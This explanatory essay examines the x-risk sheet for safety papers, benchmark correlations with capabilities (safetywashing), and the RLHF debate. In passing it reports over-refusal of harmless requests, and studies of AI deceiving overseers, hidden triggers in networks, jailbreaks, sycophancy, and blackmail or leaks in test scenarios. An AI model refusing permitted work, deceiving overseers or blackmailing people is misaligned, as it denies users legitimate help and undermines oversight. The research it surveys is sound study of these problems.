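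Authors tick Box 8, on competitive pressure, if the approach strongly trades off against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic value. Competing companies will tend to drop such a method, so Hendrycks and Mazeika take a tick as evidence that the method is not viable unless firm regulations require it.

### Questions 9 to 15: capabilities and loose ends

The next six questions ask whether the work also makes AI more capable, a side effect the guide calls a capabilities externality. According to the guide, capability gains aren't bad in themselves and can make the world either safer or more dangerous, so the overall effect of a method that improves both safety and general capabilities is unclear.

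Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The simplest good answer is that the work improves safety and has no appreciable effect on capabilities. Question 10, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a devil's advocate question, requires authors to name a way the work could hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks.

Boxes 11 to 14 look for signs of capability gains:

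| Box | Authors tick it if | Why it is a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 11. General tasks | the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | progress on those tasks is itself a capability gain |
| 12. General goals | the work helps research toward goals such as classification, efficiency, helpfulness, reasoning or planning | improving these makes most systems more capable |
| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | a skill that goes with intelligence in people may do so in machines |
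| 14. Safety via capabilities | safety improves along with other capabilities, or because of them | recent progress already gives safety researchers plenty to work on |

Box 12 lists more than a dozen goals, including "executing clear instructions". Researchers who train a language model to follow instructions better would have to tick it, even though many of them regard this work as safety research. The sheet therefore takes a position in a dispute that conference impact statements don't address.

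Question 15 is open and invites clarifications and uncertainties. In the examples, it is mostly where the authors defend their boxes.

### The five example sheets

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, two of which they had written themselves. One of their own papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that score an AI player's moral conduct, and the other was on anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model has seen before. The remaining three papers covered training image classifiers to resist attacks, finding and removing hidden triggers in neural networks, and a theorem about when AI agents tend to seek power.

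| Subject of the paper | Boxes ticked | Reason given under question 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks (adversarial training) | 6 and 8 | for 8 only: accuracy, training efficiency and ease of use all suffer |
| Moral conduct in games | 6 | humans labelled every scenario, so they can already avoid the harms |
| Anomaly detection | 13 | people have this skill to varying degrees, but human-level detection is often not enough |
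| Hidden triggers | 7 | none |
| Power-seeking | 8 | an agent without ambition may be less useful, like an employee without it |

In the sheets they fill in, Hendrycks and Mazeika never tick boxes 5, 11, 12 or 14 and never conclude that the paper failed to help. Readers therefore have no example of an unfavourable sheet, which would have been at least as instructive as the favourable ones.

Some of the empty boxes are debatable. To run the experiments on games in a reasonable time, the research team changed a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Efficiency is one of the goals listed in box 12, and the team acknowledges under question 10 that the change "contributes to general capabilities research". The box is empty because the change was minor and other tools already offered similar speed. Box 5 is also empty for the power-seeking paper, which proves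 a theorem and demonstrates nothing on leading-edge models. The lack of such a demonstration is one of the grounds for ticking that box. These judgements are reasonable, but a less sympathetic reader could reasonably have ticked both boxes.

### The sheet for adversarial training

The most interesting example is the sheet for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer attacks the model while training it. In symbols, the developer looks for model settings θ that solve

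min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ a change to the image no larger than a fixed limit, and *L* a measure of the model's error. The inner step finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. The outer step adjusts the model to classify the altered images correctly, and training repeats the two steps many times.

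Under question 1, the sheet connects this to existential risk through proxy misspecification. Developers often can't give an AI system their intended goal, so they give it a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as a score from another model. A capable system pursuing that score would behave like an attacker with full knowledge of the proxy and exploit every flaw in it. If developers could train the proxy to resist attacks, it would be safer to pursue. According to the sheet, the usual limits on the size of a change to an image may be irrelevant to proxies, but the training method could still transfer.

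Under question 2, it lists the direct effects as reduced vulnerability, proxies that are harder to misspecify or game, and less risk of an AI "aggressively executing wrong routines". The diffuse effects are defence in depth, the cost of safety features, monitoring tools that are harder to attack, and a safety culture strengthened by having a metric to work on. Its scenario for question 4 is an AI that has significant power over human lives and finds a way to score highly without doing what people want.

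The sheet has ticks for problem difficulty and competitive pressure. The answer to question 9 states that the method reduces "clean accuracy", which is accuracy on unaltered images, and makes training considerably more expensive. It concludes that the work "directly improves the safety-capabilities balance" because vulnerability to attack is a real security concern, and expresses the hope that companies will find the extra security worth these drawbacks. The answer to question 10 cites other research in which adversarial training improved the overall performance of language models. All four capabilities boxes are empty. The notes under question 15 explain that this improvement was an isolated result and not part of the paper, and that most real-world image classifiers do not use adversarial training. Less expensive versions were an active area of research, so the benefits might eventually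 outweigh the drawbacks, especially in safety-critical uses.

### Can the tick and the claim both stand?

The sheet seems at first to contradict itself. The loss of accuracy and the extra cost are the reason for ticking box 8, which counts against the paper, but they also support the claim under question 9 that the balance improves.

The two answers are compatible because they concern different things. Question 9 is about a model that has had adversarial training, which makes it more resistant to attack but lowers its ordinary accuracy. Its safety has certainly advanced relative to its capabilities. Box 8 is about whether developers would want such a model, and they mostly did not.

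The claim is much weaker when applied to the world rather than to one model. Suppose a method halves a certain kind of failure, but only one developer in fifty uses it, and all developers' systems would otherwise fail equally often. Total failures of that kind then fall by 1%. A method that few developers use can greatly improve the balance in a laboratory while barely changing the systems that people use. By the guide's reasoning, the tick in box 8 means that adversarial training needs regulation to be viable, but the sheet relies on persuading companies and does not mention regulation.

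The loss of accuracy also adds nothing to safety. A researcher could improve any model's safety relative to its capabilities by making it worse at everything, if the harm it could do stayed the same. Adversarial training deserves credit only for making models more resistant to attack. The lost accuracy is evidence only that the method doesn't speed up general progress, which is worth knowing but is a much smaller claim.

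The tick and the claim are therefore consistent if "directly" in the answer to question 9 applies only to models trained this way. The effect on AI systems in general is indirect, and depends on later researchers reducing the method's cost. This also seems to be the best explanation for why the sheet lists the cost of safety features as a diffuse effect, since the paper introduced a costly feature but gave others a starting point for reducing that cost.

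Two other answers are harder to defend because they treat later work differently depending on whether it helps safety or capabilities. The sheet counts a possible future use on proxies in the paper's favor, though other researchers would have to develop it. But it leaves boxes 11 and 12 empty, treating other researchers' use of adversarial training to improve language models as separate from the paper. The sheet does disclose that improvement, so readers can correct for the inconsistency.

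The tick in box 6 has no explanation. It makes sense for images, since slight changes to a picture rarely fool people and a machine could hardly do much better. But the case for reducing existential risk under question 1 is about proxies for human values. People can approve something that only looks like what they want, so there may be plenty of room to outperform humans on that task. The tick seems to refer to image classification and the overview to advanced AI, an easy switch to make on a form that begins with the distant future and then asks about the paper.

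### How the sheet compares with the NeurIPS statement

The x-risk sheet is voluntary, unlike the 2020 NeurIPS statement. It is for researchers who already believe their work makes AI safer and who may want to test that belief or persuade others of it. Researchers with the least interest in AI safety have no reason to fill one in, though their work might affect it most.

| | NeurIPS statement, 2020 | X-risk sheet |
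|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | every author, as a condition of submission | authors of safety papers who choose to |
| Subject | any effect on society | existential risk and general capabilities |
| A good answer | discusses both good and bad outcomes | explains how risk falls, why safety gains more than capabilities, and what could go wrong |
| What a critic can check | the claims an author happened to make | most boxes, against the paper itself |

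Readers can check an x-risk sheet more easily than a NeurIPS impact statement. The author of a NeurIPS statement could leave a subject out, and readers would have to notice that it was missing. Every sheet has the same questions in the same order, so omissions are easy to see. A reader who doubts an empty box 8 can look in the paper for lost accuracy or longer training, and one who doubts an empty box 5 can ask for results on a newer model. The scenarios in question 4 are much harder to check because they describe systems that did not exist when the authors wrote about them. A critic can only ask whether the scenario is plausible and whether the method would help in it.

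The instructions weaken this advantage by having authors leave a box empty if the question is not applicable. An empty box can therefore mean that the answer is no, that the question doesn't apply, or that nobody thought about it. Readers had the same difficulty in 2020 when authors wrote only "Not applicable". A third option for each box would have solved the problem. Written answers can be just as uninformative. The power-seeking paper's whole answer to the devil's advocate question is "N/A".

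Nobody scores the answers. The sheet warns at the start that individual responses do not decisively show whether work is relevant to reducing existential risk, and Hendrycks and Mazeika set no number of ticks at which a paper fails. This is sensible because the questions are rough indicators. A strict rule about box 8 would discourage ambitious work on power-seeking agents, which will probably always conflict with somebody's commercial interests. Without scores, authors also have less reason to hide a drawback. The downside is that an author can tick every box, write a confident paragraph under question 9 and still conclude that the work makes the world safer.

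Question 9 matters most for that conclusion, and authors can answer it without evidence. Elsewhere in the guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure the safety gain and the effect on general capabilities. The sheet does not ask for either measurement, and none of the five examples includes numbers in its answer to question 9.

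## Can a paper show that it improves safety more than capabilities?

Question 9 of the x-risk sheet, on whether a paper improves safety more than general capabilities, is hard to answer because ordinary progress in AI already improves many measures of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give several examples. Pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large general dataset before teaching it a specific task, makes models more accurate and more robust. An agent that better predicts the results of its actions is more capable and less likely to cause an accident. Safety work can also improve capabilities. Training a language model to satisfy its users tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

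A higher safety score therefore doesn't show that a paper achieved anything general progress would not have. Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to improve safety more than general progress would, and they propose a way to measure this.

### Three models

Model B is safer than model A, the starting point, and has the same general capabilities. Model C is both safer and more capable than A. Its extra capability is a capabilities externality, which could help or harm safety, so C's overall effect is harder to judge than B's.

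To tell safety improvements from capability improvements, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much their method improves a specific safety goal, such as resistance to attack. They also recommend measuring its effect on something that tends to rise with general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) or scores in Atari games.

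In a hypothetical example, each point of accuracy that researchers add to an image classifier by ordinary methods also raises its anomaly detection score by half a point.

| Model | Accuracy | Anomaly detection | Detection expected from accuracy | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| B | 76 | 82 | 80 | 2 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 82 | 0 |

B and C detect anomalies equally well, and a paper that reported only detection would present them as equal successes. But C's two extra points are what four points of accuracy would normally bring, so its developers have gained nothing beyond the trend. With *b* for the slope of the trend, the calculation is

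gain beyond trend = change in safety − *b* × change in capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of a "safety-capabilities ratio" but give no formula. Subtracting the trend fits their reasoning better than dividing one score by the other, since the quotient would depend on the units.

A method that raised accuracy by four points and detection by five would gain three points beyond the trend, more than B, but would also make the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would say that it improves the safety-capabilities balance, though they suggest that more cautious researchers aim for methods like B, which leave capabilities roughly unchanged. A method that lowered accuracy with no change in detection would also show a gain under the formula, so authors need to report both raw changes.

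### The real plot for anomaly detection

Hendrycks and Mazeika plot the ImageNet accuracy of image classifiers against their performance at anomaly detection. The usual measure of detection is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. Among classifiers trained in the standard way, the more accurate ones also detect anomalies better. A method for improving capabilities leaves a classifier about as good at detection as its accuracy would predict. A method aimed at detection can raise detection above that level with little change in accuracy.

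If the trend continued to perfect accuracy, detection would still reach only about 88%. That is a good reason to work on detection separately, although the linear trend may not hold that far beyond the plotted models.

The plot shows that safety and capability can be separated for one safety measure in one kind of model. To use the same method elsewhere, an author needs enough ordinary models to draw the trend and a gain larger than those models' usual scatter around it. If ordinary classifiers often land two points above or below the line, a two-point gain may be luck.

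### Testing the benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. If more capable models always score higher on a safety benchmark, developers can raise their score by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice safetywashing and report the first broad test of which benchmarks allow it. Hendrycks had the idea for the study and Mazeika co-authored it, so it extends their guide rather than checking it independently.

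They first needed a single number for general capability. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same mean and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is that weighting, then

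capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

For each safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capabilities scores. It is 100% if the two scores rank the models in the same order, −100% if the orders are reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, used for college admission in the United States, have a correlation of 81.5%.

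| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | supervising AI on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | resistance to misleading text | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
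| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | resistance to automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | ethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores always mean safer models, so a negative correlation means more capable models scored lower on safety. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capabilities. Correlations with the computing power used in training were similar, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA.

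A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to its correlation with capabilities. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but their correlations differed. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records what a model does in a game. Correlations also varied widely among benchmarks for resisting attacks. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments about which research helps safety are unreliable, and that researchers should report the correlation for new safety benchmarks.

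The results for image classifiers support the x-risk sheet for adversarial training. Among 63 adversarially trained models, resistance to the attack used in their training had a −41.8% correlation with ordinary accuracy, so improving accuracy would not have produced that resistance as a side effect. The study didn't cover anomaly detection, interpretability or hidden triggers because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks.

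### How the choice of metric changes the answer

The clearest case in the study is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident in each of many answers, 70% of them are right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in language models, while another measure, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

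The Brier score combines two quantities. If *c* is the confidence a model states and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, then for the answers it gives, the score is

average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. The second term is 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.09 for the more accurate one. Because lower is better, the more accurate model gets the better "calibration" score even though it is no better calibrated.

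*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which models decide whether recorded sessions of AI agents are unsafe. Its headline measure, F1, had a 76% correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe sessions that a model correctly recognises as safe, had a correlation of only 16%. Both measures come from the same models' answers to the same questions, so authors could truthfully describe R-Judge as closely tied to capabilities or almost independent of them, depending on which measure they reported.

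Specificity has the lower correlation, but a model could score perfectly on it by calling every session safe. F1 instead rewards calling every session unsafe. If a share π of the sessions is unsafe, a model that does this scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could to some extent tell safe sessions from unsafe ones.

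### Why a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good

Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capabilities does not show that a benchmark is good. If researchers graded models by flipping coins, the correlation would be close to zero.

Even a plausible safety benchmark can give less capable models better scores. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task an AI agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It may have refused more often than the others, but it may also have failed more often at tasks it was willing to do.

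The correlations are uncertain. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 30% among 26 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10% to 60%. Ren and colleagues' 40% threshold lies inside that range, so they can't be confident that CrowS-Pairs and Discrim-Eval fall below it. Correlations from smaller samples are much less reliable. Wang and colleagues at first found an 85% correlation between specificity on R-Judge and MMLU scores among nine models, but it fell to 16% among 20. They also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm among seven models, which disappeared among 18. An author who follows the advice to report a correlation but tests only a handful of models could easily publish a meaningless one.

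A high correlation with capabilities also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures nothing important, since more capable models may really be better at avoiding misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, and argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that larger models won't solve. This is sensible as long as ordinary progress brings the property to an adequate level, but a failure that becomes rarer with every generation may still be too common in a system that controls something dangerous.

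A benchmark that correlates with capabilities can also be useful within a single paper. If researchers compare one model before and after applying a new technique, the Brier score may isolate calibration quite well. Ren and colleagues think such careful uses don't last once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias with two sets of questions, one where the passage leaves the answer open and one where it supplies the answer. BBQ's creators presented the second set as a comparison for the first. Google DeepMind reported results on the second set as a safety measure, although its correlation with capabilities was 76.8%.

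### What newer models show

In the broadest later test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), who are independent of Hendrycks's group, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They removed benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or barely distinguished between models, which left 48. They checked whether benchmarks for the same property ranked models alike, and whether benchmarks for different properties ranked them differently.

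Models' rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to their capability rankings than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held when Desai and colleagues separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

They also found that accuracy on BBQ still correlates more closely with reasoning than with other measures of bias. In one question, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

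Low correlations between safety and capability benchmarks can come from how researchers grade the answers. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by a language model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing did. A multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did, but differently from refusal benchmarks with free-form answers. The capability benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' score mostly have fixed right answers, so a safety benchmark graded by a language model could seem independent of capabilities partly because it is graded differently.

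Safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with capabilities also don't measure a single quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses nine benchmarks from Ren and colleagues' data and finds that many correlate very weakly with one another, except for three jailbreak tests. A paper may therefore improve scores on one benchmark while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse. Desai and colleagues give the well-known example that models better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones. An author who measured only general knowledge and refusal of harmful requests would miss this problem.

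Some newer benchmarks separate safety from capabilities. In their 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and advised safety researchers to work on the last two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing models' answers under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

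Studies have used ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, to measure both capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, used the ratings as a measure of capability and found that its safety scores had a correlation of only about 10% with them. Ren and colleagues had earlier analysed these ratings as a benchmark of alignment, and found a 62.1% correlation with capabilities.

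Developers' choices seem to explain much of the difference in models' safety that capabilities don't. Wang and colleagues tested how well about 40 models resisted jailbreaks and avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. After they adjusted for capability, models from different companies still differed considerably. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released up to October 2025. According to techUK's summary, the institute found that more capable models did not necessarily have better safeguards, and that some systems had improved much more than others.

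### Does safety research need more capable models?

Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to avoid capabilities externalities can hinder safety research if some safety problems appear only in advanced models. Researchers who want to study how an AI system deceives its overseers need a system that can do so, and improving capabilities might be the quickest way to get one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on, whereas capabilities research is not neglected. Safety researchers can let others build more capable models and then study them. This reply is strong for academic teams, which can use new models as companies release them. It is weaker for problems that researchers can study only by training a model themselves, though even then they could often use others' published methods.

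Faster progress may also leave less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what happens if AI develops twice as fast. Models at each capability level then remain the best available for half as long, so researchers have half as much time to use them for safety work before more capable ones replace them. Expected safety progress at each level therefore falls, assuming safety researchers get no more done per month when progress speeds up. More money and more helpful AI could make up some of the difference, though the paper predicts that fierce competition will draw people and computing power away from safety.

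Some companies argue that they should race ahead of less careful competitors because they have the best intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika find it highly dubious that any group could keep a large lead, and doubt that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety.

### The dispute over human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most contested case. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first model to score well with the second. Safety researchers developed RLHF for language models as a step toward AI that does what people want, but it also made language models much more useful. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, training on what users prefer in summaries, answers and code can amount to making a model more generally intelligent, and Ren and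 colleagues' results for MT-Bench are consistent with this.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers could not work productively on harder alignment problems until they had put the basic solution into practice and seen where it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, use the same components. He also thought that most effective safety work would happen on systems much closer to being dangerous, so a small delay before then would have little value. Avoiding the method might backfire, he argued, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then be more abrupt.

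Christiano responded to the charge that the method had sped up AI by saying that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to accelerate it. He added that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. Much later, he added a footnote with a "wild" guess that his work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

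A commenter was baffled that Christiano could say this just after the success of ChatGPT, which the commenter thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its human-feedback training. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had affected competition as much as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities would have. Christiano answered that ChatGPT mattered because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected training on good example dialogues instead would have had a very similar effect.

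In the discussion under the post, the two turned out to disagree less than it had first seemed. The commenter was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano agreed this was plausible and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the $10 billion would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary investment would, because more of it would go directly toward that goal.

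Christiano and the commenter both looked for evidence on whether human feedback was essential. OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, one trained on highly rated examples and the other with full RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But OpenAI may have trained them on different data, which would make the comparison less reliable. The commenter cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as an example of what happened without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". However, the commenter was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

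The commenter was right that RLHF was not separate from capabilities. ChatGPT's popularity is much weaker evidence that RLHF caused the surge in investment, because the free chat interface arrived at the same time. A controlled experiment could have shown how much human feedback improved a given model, but not how investors would react or whether a competitor would have introduced the method a year later.

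Christiano's estimate also leaves out the benefits he claimed, which are even harder to measure. He did not count every improvement to RLHF as safety research. Researchers should have to argue that their work addresses an important failure, which is roughly what Question 1 of the x-risk sheet requires.

### Safety that nobody wants to pay for

Avoiding capability gains altogether can conflict with another of Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommendations, which is to make safety features less burdensome so that developers will adopt them. Whether the two conflict depends on which model a paper uses as its baseline.

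In another invented example, an ordinary classifier gets 80% of images right, but 0% when somebody attacks it. An existing defence raises the score under attack to 40% but lowers ordinary accuracy to 60%. A new version of the defence keeps the 40% and restores ordinary accuracy to 72%. Compared with the old defence, the new version gains 12 points of capability and nothing in safety, so it looks like the kind of work that safety researchers should avoid. But compared with the ordinary classifier, it gains 40 points of safety and loses eight of capability.

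The ordinary classifier is the better baseline if most companies would otherwise use it. For those companies the new version adds no capability, and it may be the first defence they are willing to adopt. The old defence is the right baseline for the few companies that already use it. An author can report both comparisons, but can't know from the experiment how many companies are in each group.

Safety features can also create risk. A company may deploy a system sooner because it has a safety feature, even if the feature is less reliable than the company thinks. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many companies had no credible safety effort in 2022, so a false sense of security was mainly a problem for the future. That was reasonable at the time, but it is less reassuring once companies advertise their safeguards.

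### What a paper can establish

A paper can show how much a method improved a particular safety score on particular models, and how general capabilities changed. With enough comparison models, it can also show that the gain exceeded the ordinary trend. Other researchers can repeat these measurements, which makes such a result much stronger than an unsupported claim that the work "improves the safety-capabilities balance". The paper still needs a separate argument that the score represents real safety, because the measurements don't show this.

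A researcher can't establish who will use her method or what they will build on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's second measurement is meant to show whether a method *can be used* to increase general capabilities, and a few benchmark results can't settle that. If she finds no increase, that result applies only to the model she tested and the way she applied the method. Another team may find a different use for the method, as researchers did when they used adversarial training to improve language models.

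Even an accurate measurement can go out of date. ANLI and ImageNet-A, two collections of examples chosen because earlier models got them wrong, may once have tested something distinct from general ability. But in 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on them had correlations with capabilities of 81.5% and 97.9%, respectively. An earlier claim that progress on either was separate from capabilities could have been correct when it was made.

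A rising correlation between safety scores and capabilities can also be a sign of success. Ren and colleagues point out that if developers widely adopt a good robustness technique, models may become more robust as they grow, and researchers can then move on to other problems. But the correlation would also rise if newer models did better on the benchmark only because they were larger. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to trace what developers changed between generations of models.

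## Who used x-risk sheets, and what came of them?

Very few researchers have filled in an x-risk sheet, and most of those who did worked with Hendrycks. Nine searches of arXiv for the sheet's wording found six papers with a completed sheet, not counting the five examples in the guide by Hendrycks and Mazeika. The six papers date from mid-2022 to March 2024. Six is a minimum, because the searches return only the closest matches and miss authors who reworded the questions or published elsewhere. Even if they missed nine sheets out of ten, the total would be only about sixty, whereas Silva counted 1,282 safety papers at ten conferences in 2025 alone.

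Hendrycks co-authored four of the six papers. *How Would the Viewer Feel?*, a paper on predicting people's emotional reactions to videos, may include a seventh sheet. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *An example of an emergent internal optimizer*, the paper's appendix analyses how the work bears on risks from advanced AI. The newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

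No conference, workshop or funder appears to have required the sheet. Its authors recommended it to anyone who claimed that a paper reduced existential risk, but researchers faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. The sheet also takes much longer to complete than the paragraph NeurIPS required in 2020, and most reviewers had probably never heard of it.

### Sheets by Hendrycks's group

The earliest of the six, on forecasting, started a public argument, discussed below. The group's three later sheets accompany technical papers on language models, and their authors had to defend the balance between safety and capabilities in quite different kinds of work.

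*Representation Engineering* (2023) studies how to understand and control a model through its internal representations. Question 9 of the x-risk sheet asks how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. The paper answers that the work does not improve capabilities "in any broad way", because the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. This reason is incomplete, since a nudge that made the model's answers more accurate would make it more capable in use. Scores on ordinary tasks with and without the nudge would be better evidence.

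*HarmBench* (2024) introduces a standard test for automated red-teaming. Its answer to the devil's advocate question is unusually concrete. If red-teaming tools made AI systems more reliable, companies would have a stronger economic reason to give those systems more autonomy. Developers could also use the tools to find a model's failures on ordinary tasks. The authors respond that their benchmark covers only harmful tasks, and that the danger is "currently outweighed" by the benefit for preventing malicious use. They do not say what would change that judgment.

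*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and tests ways to make a model unlearn it. Its claim about risk is easy to follow, since a model without this knowledge is less useful to an unskilled attacker. Its answer to question 4, which should describe a future scenario, is weaker. The paper says only that the work directly reduces the existential risks from malicious use of language models, and cites three sources.

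Ren and colleagues later found that the benchmark's biology scores correlated negatively with capabilities. This supports the choice of problem, since general progress was making the problem worse.

### Sheets by other researchers

The most candid of the six sheets came from outside the group. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) studies AI systems that learn from the feedback of people with specialised knowledge. It admits that better reward modelling (training a model to predict what people will approve of) may make leading systems more capable and so hasten existential risk. It adds that its main contribution is to demonstrate a problem, not to propose a general technique for solving it. Question 14 needs only a tick, but the paper also gives a written answer, which acknowledges that the work might contribute to other capability gains.

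These admissions don't settle whether the paper was worth writing. Describing a problem in reward modelling encourages other people to solve it, and the solution could improve every system trained this way. But the form was meant to tell readers what the authors thought the danger was and why they went ahead, and it does that here.

The other outside sheet, in Hou and Green's *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), shows how broadly the questions can be applied. They argue that making AI compatible with human values involves four levels: individuals and families, organisations, nations and the world. Their main example is content moderation on social media. A company that maximises engagement may harm its users, a government's rules may reflect its own citizens' values but not those of people elsewhere, and some harms cross borders.

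The body of the paper mentions existential risk only to point readers to the appendix, which makes much larger claims. There, Hou and Green write that the framework addresses existential risk directly, "by clarifying the preconditions for any real solutions". They reason that a solution that ignores any of the four levels will be flawed. For example, a method that aligned people with their government could strengthen an oppressive state. This is a serious point about alignment, but almost any work on politics or ethics could claim to clarify a precondition for solving a global problem, and under the guide's own distinction such a contribution would count as a diffuse effect.

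Their scenario for question 4 is mainly a past event, the violence against minorities in Myanmar, which they link to how social media companies ranked and moderated content. They also imagine an advanced AI built around one country's values and in conflict with another's.

Question 9 seems to have confused them. They conclude that the framework "promotes safety more than hindering it", which compares its good and bad effects on safety but leaves out capabilities. A diagram of four levels of society will not make a model better at reasoning, so they could have written that the work had no appreciable effect on capabilities. Yet they ticked box 14, for work that advances safety along with other capabilities or the study of AI. They did not explain why, though perhaps they had the study of AI in mind. Most of the capabilities questions are written for people who train models, and people who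 write about ethics or governance have little to put in reply.

### The workshop prizes

The closest thing to an incentive for this kind of analysis was a prize. The ML Safety Newsletter announced that the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 would award $100,000, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how they related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. Submissions were due by 30 September. The analyses had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies to reduce it, but they did not have to use the x-risk sheet.

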